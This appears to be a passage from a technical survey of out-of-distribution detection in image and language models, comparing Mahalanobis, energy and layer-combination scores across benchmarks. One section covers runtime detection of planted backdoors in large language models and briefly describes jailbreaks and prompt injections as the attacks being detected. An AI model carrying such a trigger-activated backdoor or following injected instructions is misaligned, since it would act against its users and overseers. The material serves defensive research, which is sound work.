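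Bitterwolf and colleagues were surprised by how poorly OOD detection worked on accurate networks that had started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Vector length seems to account for much of the poor detection. In later tests by Müller and Hein, scaling the vectors to unit length lowered one such network's FPR95 on NINCO from 57.2% to 35.8%.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran a more controlled test in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks that shared the same ID data, ImageNet, and differed only in their training recipe. Up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to be better for OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08, so further gains brought no benefit on average.

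Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, and the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, far more than the network or the detector alone. ReAct and SCALE, which alter activations before computing the energy, performed at or near their best on the standard network but could be mediocre on others. Even so, SCALE had the best average rank of all 21 detectors. They recommend more consistent methods, such as nearest neighbor and relative Mahalanobis, for networks with unusual training, but a designer who can test the exact network may do better with a less consistent method.

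The results of Barkley and colleagues suggest that the choice of detector may matter less for larger models. But size doesn't remove the length problem, since scaling to unit length lowered the average FPR95 of SwinV2-L, the larger version of SwinV2-B, from 41.8% to 24.7%.

### Geometry that predicts success

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that would predict how well Mahalanobis scores work. Two proved useful together.

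The first is the spectral slope, which describes how unevenly the variation within classes is spread over directions. Sort the variances along the principal directions of the within-class covariance from largest to smallest, λ₁ to λ_D, and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i

If each variance is 1% smaller than the one before, s is about −0.01. With 768 directions, the last variance is about 1/2,200 of the first, so the Mahalanobis formula gives a deviation in the last direction about 2,200 times as much weight as an equal deviation in the first.

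The second is local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary around a typical point. Points on a sheet of paper have a local dimension of 2 even if the sheet is curled up in a space of 768 dimensions. One can estimate it from the distances r₁ … r_k to a point's k nearest neighbors:

m = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ/r_k) over j = 1 … k)

The formula works because the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ. The distance to the j-th neighbor, r_j, is therefore about r_k·(j/k)^(1/m), and the average of log(r_j/r_k) is about −1/m.

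Across models, a lower product m·|s| was associated with a lower FPR95 for the plain, relative and label-free versions of the score. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which features that vary locally in few directions need tighter class clusters.

They then used the product to decide how strongly to scale the vectors. Their radial normalization replaces an activation vector h with

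h / ‖h‖^β

which leaves its direction alone and changes its length to ‖h‖^(1−β). A vector of length 16 keeps its length at β = 0, shrinks to 4 at β = 0.5 and to 1 at β = 1, which is Mahalanobis++. Negative values of β exaggerate differences in length. The best β differed widely between networks and OOD sets. To choose one without OOD data, they compute m·|s| for values of β from −2 to 2 and take the most pronounced peak or trough inside that range.

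The gain over Mahalanobis++ is small. Averaged over 21 networks, the FPR95 was 40.4% without scaling, 37.6% at unit length and 37.2% with the chosen β. The chosen β beat both fixed settings on 10 of the 21 networks. On a large EVA-02 model it did worse than either, at 40.2% compared with 37.0% and 37.8%. Across networks, a lower product goes with better detection, but within one network the rule usually picks the β with the highest product. The product may therefore be correlated with something that affects detection without affecting detection itself.

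### Neural collapse

When people train a classifier long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training data, its penultimate activations tend towards a very regular pattern called neural collapse. Kim and Yoon describe its four parts:

- The activation vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them.
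- The weight vector for each class lines up with its mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means, taken as vectors from the overall mean, approaches −1/(C − 1). Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes any two means are about 96° apart.

Collapse makes the Mahalanobis score more sensitive to OOD inputs that stay away from the class means. If the standard deviation within classes falls from 1 to 0.1, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an OOD input 2 units from the nearest mean rises from 4 to 400. Typical ID inputs keep about the same Mahalanobis distances, because they move closer to their class means as the covariance shrinks. In the limit of complete collapse, the covariance matrix has no inverse.

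Once all the stored vectors of each class coincide, the distance to the k-th neighbor used in the nearest-neighbor score is just the distance to the nearest class mean. The choice of k doesn't matter as long as k is smaller than the number of stored vectors in that class.

Collapse gives all ID inputs nearly the same energy score, because their logits take nearly the same set of values. In a ten-class network whose last layer has no bias terms, these might be 9 for the correct class and −1 for each of the others, which gives an energy of −9.0. An input whose activations are at the overall mean has ten logits of 0 and an energy of −2.3, so the score separates it clearly from ID inputs. Collapse doesn't help the score detect deviations that leave the logits unchanged, since the energy stays at −9.0.

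None of these scores can detect an OOD input that collapses onto a class mean along with the ID inputs, so tighter clusters don't guarantee better detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that some strong forms of regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, compressed the feature space and made ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Real networks also collapse only partly. Some can't collapse fully, because a thousand equally spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions and ViT-B has only 768 activations. Kim and Yoon give this as a reason their variance-based score separates ID from OOD images less clearly on ViT-B.

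### What the OOD test sets contain

Some of the differences between networks come from the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each OOD set commonly used with ImageNet, looking for objects from ImageNet's own classes.

| OOD set | Images with ImageNet objects |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
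| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a class that overlaps with an ImageNet class, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as the zebra in a picture labeled "striped".

A detector that accepts 95% of ID images should also accept about 95% of the ID images wrongly included in an OOD test set. These make up 59.5% of Places, so the detector's FPR95 there would be at least 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%, even if it rejected every image that is really OOD. Sun, Guo and Li tested ReAct on both Places and Textures, so at least part of the error they measured probably came from correctly accepting ID images.

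Contamination also penalises better networks. In one image of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence and got credit for detecting an OOD image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with the MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, so the contaminated set had understated the Mahalanobis score's advantage.

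NINCO avoids this problem with 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. ImageNet-OOD, by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes, and people checked it too, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). A clean set can still be very hard. The best detector in the NINCO study accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

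The choice between near-OOD and far-OOD sets can change which score looks best. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over the 44 networks of Müller and Hein.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.6 | 44.0 |
| Energy | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Nearest neighbor | 69.5 | 35.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 29.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 30.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9 | 23.0 |

Nearest neighbor scores 9 points higher than the MSP on far-OOD images but 4 points lower on near-OOD ones. The relative Mahalanobis score does better than the plain one only on the near sets, NINCO and SSB-Hard. The gap between near and far results is partly due to contamination, since about two in five SSB-Hard images contain ImageNet objects.

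Tuning on OOD data can also distort a comparison, as it did for the original Mahalanobis detector. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) avoided this by tuning every method on random noise and computing the Mahalanobis distance only at the last layer, which left no layer weights to learn. But noise is an extreme kind of far-OOD data, so settings that suit it may not suit near-OOD images, a problem Mahalanobis++ avoids because it has no settings to tune.

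### Checks that need only ID data

A designer with the network and its training data can test for the length problem before seeing any OOD input. They can draw artificial vectors from the fitted Gaussians and compare their lengths with those of the real vectors. They can also plot vector length against the Mahalanobis score for held-out ID images. If longer vectors consistently get higher scores, the score is partly measuring length.

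Both versions of the score flag ID images from some classes more often than others. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ImageNet test images, the plain Mahalanobis score on SwinV2-B flagged images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and Mahalanobis++ flagged images from 728. Random flagging would reach about 900 classes.

A third check measures how far each class's covariance Σ_c departs from the shared Σ. Müller and Hein compute

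A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

and average (uᵀAu)² over all directions u of length 1, then over classes. If every class's variance were 50% above or below the shared one in every direction, the result would be 0.25. SwinV2-B scores 0.26 before scaling and 0.12 after, while the "augreg" ViT-B/16 scores 0.05 both times.

They report this number for eleven networks. On ten of them, scaling lowered both the number and the FPR95 on NINCO. On the eleventh, the "augreg" network, the number stayed the same and the FPR95 rose. At least on these networks, the check is therefore a good guide to whether scaling will help.

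The deviation is a poor guide to which network to use. Before scaling, an EVA-02 network with a deviation of 0.21 had an FPR95 of 31.7% on NINCO, while a version of ViT-B/16 with a deviation of only 0.12 had an FPR95 of 56.2%. ID data can show that a score's assumptions fail, but they don't show where OOD inputs will land. To choose between networks, a designer still needs a clean set of OOD images similar to those the system is likely to receive.

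## Which layers should be read?

Nearly every detector so far used the penultimate layer, or logits computed from it. But a deep network has dozens of earlier layers, and a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor score can use any of them. In one of the medical tests below, moving the Mahalanobis score to a different layer raises its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.75.

### Why the penultimate layer became the default

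Part of the reason is convenience, since the penultimate layer of an image classifier gives one short vector per image, while earlier layers give a separate set of activations for each position in the image. The first stage of a ResNet-18 has 64 activations at each of 56 × 56 positions for a standard ImageNet photograph, or about 200,000 numbers, and their covariance matrix would have 20 billion distinct entries. Detectors usually average each of the 64 activations over all positions, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the distance but discards the location of each feature in the image.

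Training also separates the classes most directly in the penultimate layer, and the link between Gaussian classes and the softmax applies only to the activations that feed the logits.

But a layer that separates the classes well may have lost the information that marks an input as unusual. Training rewards the network only for keeping differences that help it choose between classes. The network computes each layer from earlier ones, so a difference between two inputs that has completely disappeared at one stage cannot come back later.

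Suppose an early activation measures graininess, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on ID photographs. A noisy photograph with a value of 2 is 10 standard deviations from the mean. If graininess doesn't help to identify the class, a later layer may add it, with a weight of 0.01, to a class-related activation whose standard deviation is 1. The noise then shifts the sum by about 0.01 standard deviations, far too little to detect. The Mahalanobis distance can magnify small deviations only in directions where ID data hardly vary, and the sum leaves no separate direction for graininess.

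New classes pose the opposite problem. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has much the same edges, colours and textures as photographs of familiar ones, so its early activations may look ordinary. The way its parts combine is unusual, and mainly the later layers represent that.

### The layer weights of 2018

Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score separately at several blocks of a DenseNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Earlier blocks often had a higher AUROC than the last one, for example on Tiny ImageNet, on LSUN and on adversarial images. Their full detector therefore adds up the scores M₁ … M_L from all the blocks:

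score(x) = α₁M₁(x) + α₂M₂(x) + … + α_L M_L(x)

Logistic regression learns the weights α that best separate 1,000 ID images from 1,000 OOD images. A block that doesn't help separate them should get a weight near zero.

The weights thus depend on labelled OOD examples, and the detector sometimes did much worse when Lee and colleagues tuned it on adversarial images instead. Later researchers therefore had another reason to use one fixed layer. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) compared detectors without using any known OOD examples. It used only the penultimate block, on the grounds that there was no proper way to choose the weights. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) tested both the penultimate layer and an equally weighted sum over all layers.

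### Different shifts stand out at different depths

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured the Mahalanobis score after every operation in a ResNet-18 that classified chest X-rays. When they pasted grey squares onto held-out scans, detection was best in the earlier layers and poor at the last hidden layer. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth, and the layer weights that suited one shape made detection of the other worse.

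They then tested two realistic shifts. In one, the network was trained only on scans without medical devices, and the OOD scans showed pacemakers. In the other, it was trained only on men's scans, and the OOD scans were women's. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
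| Mahalanobis, sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The best layer for detecting pacemakers was the 51st operation, and the best for detecting women's scans was the 44th. A designer could not have known this in advance, but leaving out the last hidden layer recovered most of the gain without anyone having to pick the best layer.

Because no single weighting suited every shift, Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed using a separate detector for each of four parts of the network and flagging an image if any detector's score crossed its threshold. On the two realistic shifts together, this had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on ID and on OOD images) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for one sum with optimised weights. But they chose the thresholds that worked best on these same shifts, so 71.4% is an upper bound. Using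 several detectors also increases false alarms. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of ID images, together they flag 18.5%. To keep the total at 5%, each could flag only about 1.3%.

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a similar test with the energy score, applying its formula to a hidden layer's activations instead of the logits. Hidden activations aren't class scores, so the result has no link to the softmax. It mostly reflects the layer's largest activation.

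With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, they applied 19 kinds of corruption to the test images, such as blur, fog and added noise. Energy at the logits had an average AUROC of 0.78, while energy at the best hidden layer for each corruption averaged 0.94. Several of the good layers were near the start of the network. For images of new classes, the best layers tended to come later, and the gain was smaller and less reliable:

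| Network and ID data | Near-OOD, logits | Near-OOD, best hidden layer | Far-OOD, logits | Far-OOD, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

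On near-OOD images, even the best hidden layer sometimes did much worse than the logits. This fits the idea that the network has to combine low-level features before a new class looks unusual. Using early layers also causes false positives, because a detector that responds to brightness or blur will flag many pictures of familiar objects.

### Choosing the layer with OOD labels

Guglielmo and Masana call the "best hidden layer" in these results an oracle because it is chosen after seeing which images are OOD, so it is not a usable detector. The direction of the score is chosen the same way. Some of the best layers gave OOD images lower energy than ID images, and the score was reversed for those layers, so the oracle's AUROC could not fall below 0.5 at any layer.

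To do without the oracle, they combined each image's energies from all layers into one vector and measured its distance from the training images' vectors. With nearest-neighbor distance, the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.85 on near-OOD images and 0.89 on far-OOD images, lower than the 0.88 and 0.91 from the logits alone. The oracle's advantage disappeared because, although the layers contained useful information, these methods couldn't extract it without OOD labels.

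Every layer can also be trained to give outliers high energy. With ImageNet pictures as the outliers, this raised the far-OOD AUROC of a newly trained CIFAR-10 network from 0.85 to 0.98 but lowered its classification accuracy from 82.3% to 78.2%. It also made some corruptions harder to detect than with the ordinary logits. The AUROC for zoom blur, for instance, fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

Real OOD examples help only if they resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) refitted the 2018 layer weights using one OOD set at a time. The weights favoured early layers for some shifts in microscope images of tumors, middle layers for some shifts in surgical video and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, SSB-Hard and NINCO, led to different weights.

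The next table compares the AUROC for the penultimate layer alone, the learned layer weights, and PRISM, a third method that uses no OOD data.

| ID data | Penultimate layer | Learned weights | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Tumor images | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Surgical video | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Brain scans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

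On ImageNet, adding layers brought a good detector's performance close to chance. The regression could have given the earlier layers no weight, so it probably favored layers that worked on the OOD images used for tuning but failed on the test images. On the medical data, the learned weights worked best, and a hospital that already has examples of the faults it expects might reasonably use learned weights. However, good performance on those faults is little evidence of how the detector would handle an unexpected one.

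### Why adding layers can hurt

Adding up raw distances across layers gives some layers far more influence than others. If a layer's activations follow a Gaussian distribution, its squared Mahalanobis distance averages D, the number of activations, with a standard deviation of √(2D). The standard deviation is about 11 for a layer with 64 activations and 64 for a layer with 2,048. An OOD input whose squared distance is 5 standard deviations above average in the smaller layer raises the sum by about 57, which is less than one standard deviation in the larger layer.

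Dividing each layer's score by its own standard deviation puts the layers on the same scale, but uninformative layers still add noise to the sum. Suppose 16 layers have independent scores, and an OOD input stands out by 5 standard deviations in just one of them. That layer alone has an AUROC of nearly 1. The sum of all 16 scores has a standard deviation of 4, so the same input stands out by only 1.25 standard deviations and the AUROC falls to 0.81. Scores from real layers are correlated, so the exact figures will differ.

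PRISM joins the layers before computing any score:

1. Average each layer's activations over all positions and scale the resulting vector to length 1, so that no layer dominates because its activations are large.
2. Join the vectors end to end and find the 512 directions in which the joined vectors of the training images vary most.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis score within those directions, and the squared length of whatever lies outside them.
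4. Multiply the two numbers.

All of PRISM's statistics come from ID data. Its AUROC averaged 0.94 over the natural, medical and industrial tests, compared with 0.89 for Mahalanobis++, the best single-layer method. Using 128 or 768 directions instead of 512 changed the average by less than 0.005. On ImageNet, however, PRISM only matched the result from using the penultimate layer alone, so the earlier layers seem to have added nothing there.

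Two other methods combine layers and leave the designer few choices. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates an importance weight for each layer of a pre-trained transformer, uses the weights to blend the layers' activation vectors, and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. It can also fine-tune a small share of the network's parameters on ID data. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) computes an average activation vector for each class at each of several hidden layers. At each layer, it finds the highest cosine similarity between a new input and these averages, then combines the results across layers. A small set of ID examples is enough to compute the averages.

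### Selecting layers by entropy

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) looks for useful combinations of layers in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of short texts such as "a photo of a dog". A softmax over the similarities gives class probabilities, and a low top probability suggests an OOD image. The paper computes the top probability at every layer by passing the intermediate vectors through CLIP's final projection.

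In most of the networks they tested, no single intermediate layer clearly beat the last one. Averaging the last layer's probability with those of a few others often helped. To choose the others without OOD data, they took a set of unlabelled ID images, sorted each combination's scores into the bins of a histogram and computed the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_B log p_B)

where p_b is the share of images in bin b. With four bins, scores spread evenly have an entropy of 1.39, and scores with 97% of the images in one bin and 1% in each of the others have an entropy of 0.17. The method keeps the combination with the lowest entropy, on the theory that tightly grouped ID scores leave more room for OOD images to stand out.

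With ImageNet as the ID data, the selected combination of layers lowered the average FPR95 of a CLIP ViT-B/16 from 42.3% to 30.7%. Among the OOD sets, FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a set of scene photographs. Three to six layers worked best. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, the selected combination barely lowered the average (from 37.2% to 37.1%), and averaging more layers tended to make detection worse.

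Low entropy does not guarantee good detection, because a combination that gave every image the same score, ID or OOD, would have the lowest possible entropy and be useless. In the tests on CLIP, picking layers at random did about as well on average as informed selection, though the results varied widely. The benefit may therefore come largely from averaging a few layers, and the entropy rule may mainly help avoid bad combinations.

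*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) applied the entropy rule to medical versions of CLIP. Early layers worked best for microscope images of tissue, where texture matters most, and middle layers for brain scans. With fewer than 1,000 ID images, the number of histogram bins affected which layers the rule chose, and a poorly chosen number lowered the AUROC by up to 0.19. Averaging the entropy over five bin counts made the choice of layers much more stable.

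Even a stable choice of layers works for some shifts and not others. With BioMedCLIP and tissue images as the ID data, the original rule raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.46 to almost 1 but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.53 to 0.32. With the averaged entropies, the near-OOD AUROC was still only 0.36. Both rules use only ID images, so they can't account for the kind of shift that will occur.

### Combining layers in text classifiers

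Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, found a similar pattern in text. They fine-tuned BERT-style language models on classification tasks in four languages, with 2 to 150 classes, and tested them on more than 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. For a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best layer depended on the OOD dataset and was rarely the last.

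The layers can be combined before or after scoring. Colombo and colleagues, in *Beyond Mahalanobis Distance for Textual OOD Detection* (2022), combined the activation vectors with a power mean and computed one score from the result. They could do this because all layers of a transformer have the same number of activations. For values h₁ … h_L of the same activation at L layers, the power mean is ((h₁ᵖ + … + h_Lᵖ)/L)^(1/p), which is the ordinary average when p = 1. Darrin and colleagues instead computed a score at every layer and treated the list of scores as a new vector. They fitted an ordinary anomaly detector to the lists from the training texts and used it to check whether a new text's list was unusual.

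One such detector, the isolation forest, splits the data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate an input from the rest. Unusual inputs need fewer splits. Another, a form of data depth, projects the training lists and the new one onto a random direction and computes the share of training lists on each side of the new one. It then averages the smaller share over many directions. This average is close to one half for a central point and close to zero for an outlier.

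The table gives average AUROCs. The cosine score is based on the highest cosine similarity between an input and any training text.

| Method | Mahalanobis at each layer | Cosine at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average of all layers' scores | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Power mean of the activations | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Isolation forest on the scores | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Data depth on the scores | 0.81 | 0.99 |

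Averaging the Mahalanobis scores of all layers worked much worse than using the last layer alone, but the isolation forest worked well on the same scores. It can flag an unusual pattern across layers even when no single score is extreme. This may explain why the best combination beat an oracle that always used the best single layer for each dataset.

None of these methods needs OOD examples to fit. But Darrin and colleagues chose the 0.99 from 24 combinations tested on the same benchmark, so it is probably somewhat too high. The isolation forest's gain is smaller but more dependable, because it outperformed the last layer for all three kinds of score they tried.

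### Backdoors at different depths

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model and that a trigger in the prompt sets off. To detect it without knowing the trigger, Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor how much each layer changes the activations. They use the activation vector h_ℓ at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compute the change from one layer to the next:

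δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

Each layer's score is the Mahalanobis distance of this change from its average on 200 clean prompts, computed with variances but no correlations. After the scores are put on a common scale, a second Mahalanobis distance combines them. It includes the correlations between layers' scores and uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to make the estimate stable.

They planted 14 backdoors, one at a time, in each of four language models. The table divides each model's layers into thirds. For each third, it gives the average AUROC of a single layer's distance and the number of backdoors for which the best layer was in that third.

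| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Best layer early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0 / 4 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0 / 3 / 11 |

On average, the late layers were best in all four models, though in Llama-3 they hardly beat the middle ones. The best single layer was most often in the middle for Llama-3 and late for Qwen and Gemma, so a layer chosen on one model may work poorly on another. The best layers also differed by type of attack. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, stood out most in the first few layers, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model is asked to process, in the middle ones.

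The combined score missed 0.9% of backdoor attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3. The last two figures each exclude one backdoor that also affected the model's behavior on clean prompts. Including those backdoors raises the figures to 6.8% and 9.4%. The detector flagged between 12% and 16% of clean prompts, although Min and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 10%.

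Reading every layer avoids guessing which one to use, but it can weaken a signal that is strong in only a few layers. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, a single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score combined across layers missed 10% of the attacks.

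## How are the scores computed on a language model?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. A 300-token prompt therefore has 300 vectors at the penultimate layer, and the detector's designer has to choose which ones to compare. The designer also has to choose what to compare them with, because a model that writes text has no fixed classes from which to compute the means for a Mahalanobis score, and its training data are often too broad or too secret to use as the reference set.

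### Intent classifiers

Text classifiers avoid most of these choices. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, to sort requests to chatbots by intent. The network had labelled classes and gave one vector per request, so the class means and shared covariance could be computed exactly as in the 2018 image detector.

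Compared with the MSP, the Mahalanobis score lowered the FPR95 from 12.5% to 7.3% on CLINC150 and from 1.8% to 1.0% on ROSTD. On SNIPS, where about a quarter of the data served as unseen intents, the FPR95 fell from 18.2% to 11.2%, but results varied by about 10 points, largely depending on which intents were missing from training. Many of the remaining errors involved requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because sending a text was a known intent.

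Fine-tuning had made the intents' class means nearly equal in length and, on average, at right angles to each other. Without fine-tuning, ID and OOD requests looked almost the same. Podolskiy and colleagues also found that a single mean for all intents worked about as well as one mean per intent, and worked better with less training data. This matters for models that generate text, because they have no classes for which to compute separate means.

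### Which tokens?

The first choice is whether to score the prompt or the response. A score for the prompt is available before the model writes anything, so the system can decline to answer. But an ordinary prompt can get an unusual response, which a detector that scores only prompts would miss. In three of the seven test sets that Feng and colleagues built for safety monitors, the prompts resemble the training data and only the response is unusual, for instance because it flatters the user excessively.

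The next choice is how to turn many vectors into one score. BERT-style classifiers add a special marker at the start of the text and make their prediction from its vector. This works because each token's vector can depend on every other token. In a GPT-style model, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

For BERT-style models, averaging the vectors of all tokens can work better than using the marker's vector. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Chen, Bi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify film reviews and used newsgroup posts as OOD data. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.905 with the marker's vector and 0.932 with the average over tokens. Averaging over all layers as well raised the AUROC to almost 1.

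A third option is to score each token separately. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted one Gaussian to the individual token vectors of a pretrained model and scored each sentence by adding up its tokens' negative log-densities. About 1,000 ordinary sentences were enough to fit the Gaussian, since each supplies about 15 vectors. They tested the method on pairs of similar sentences, one acceptable and one not, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". With RoBERTa, the unacceptable sentence got the higher score in 83% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

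The same method did not give higher scores to sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress. In the early layers, it also tended to give rare words high scores, so a text with many technical terms could look unusual for that reason alone.

Another way to combine token scores is to take the largest. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for models that control robots, with a separate Mahalanobis distance at each token position. Taking the maximum keeps a single strange token from being hidden by an average, but it gives long texts more chances to trigger a false alarm, as happens when several detectors run at once.

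### Which reference set, and how many Gaussians?

The obvious reference set for a model with one narrow task is that task's training data. Choosing a reference set for a general-purpose model is harder, and *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons: companies often keep the training data secret, the data cover so much that it is hard to find anything outside them, and training has several phases with different data, so it is unclear which phase should define "familiar".

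One solution is to use a smaller set of texts that people have checked. Feng and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a safety classifier's activations on safe conversations. A monitor that combined the resulting Mahalanobis score with the classifier's output flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, but only 1% of familiar safe ones. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set lowered the Swahili rate to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many misaligned conversations in the other test sets.

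Twenty examples can change a Gaussian fitted to thousands if they lie far from its mean. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 vectors with a variance of 1 in some direction, and the 20 new ones lie 100 units from the mean in that direction. They add about 20/40,000 × 100² = 5 to the variance, so the squared distance of a similar input falls from 10,000 to about 1,700. The same change should also reduce the distance of harmful Swahili conversations.

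The reference texts don't need labels. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) builds a detector from Mahalanobis distances using only unlabelled in-domain text and improves it by fine-tuning the model on that domain.

Without labels, researchers usually fit a single Gaussian to the reference set. Li and colleagues tried mixtures of several Gaussians and found no significant improvement, but their reference texts were all ordinary English. If a reference set contained two very different kinds of text, such as legal contracts and computer code, a single Gaussian could cover the empty space between them, so that inputs falling there would be scored as familiar.

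### Summarization and translation

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the Mahalanobis score to models that write text. They fine-tuned one model to summarize BBC news articles and trained another to translate English into French. Both have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The detector works as follows:

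1. Average the encoder's last-layer vectors over all input tokens, and the decoder's over all output tokens.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the averaged vectors of the training inputs, and another to those of the correct outputs in the training data.
3. Fit two background Gaussians in the same way to a broad corpus, using outputs that the model itself writes.
4. For a new text, compute the squared distance to the task's Gaussian and subtract the squared distance to the background Gaussian.

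This gives a relative Mahalanobis score for the input and another for the output. For summarization, the background corpus was C4, a large collection of English web pages. For translation, it was ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web. Because step 3 uses the model's own outputs, nobody has to write summaries of thousands of web pages. These outputs may also contain the kinds of flaws the model produces on unfamiliar text, which increases the contrast with the correct outputs.

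The table gives AUROCs for some of the test sets. Perplexity, explained below, measures how improbable the model finds its own output.

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Input, plain | Input, relative | Output, plain | Output, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summarization* | | | | | |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
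| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| *Translation* | | | | | |
| News from 2014 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Medical texts | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
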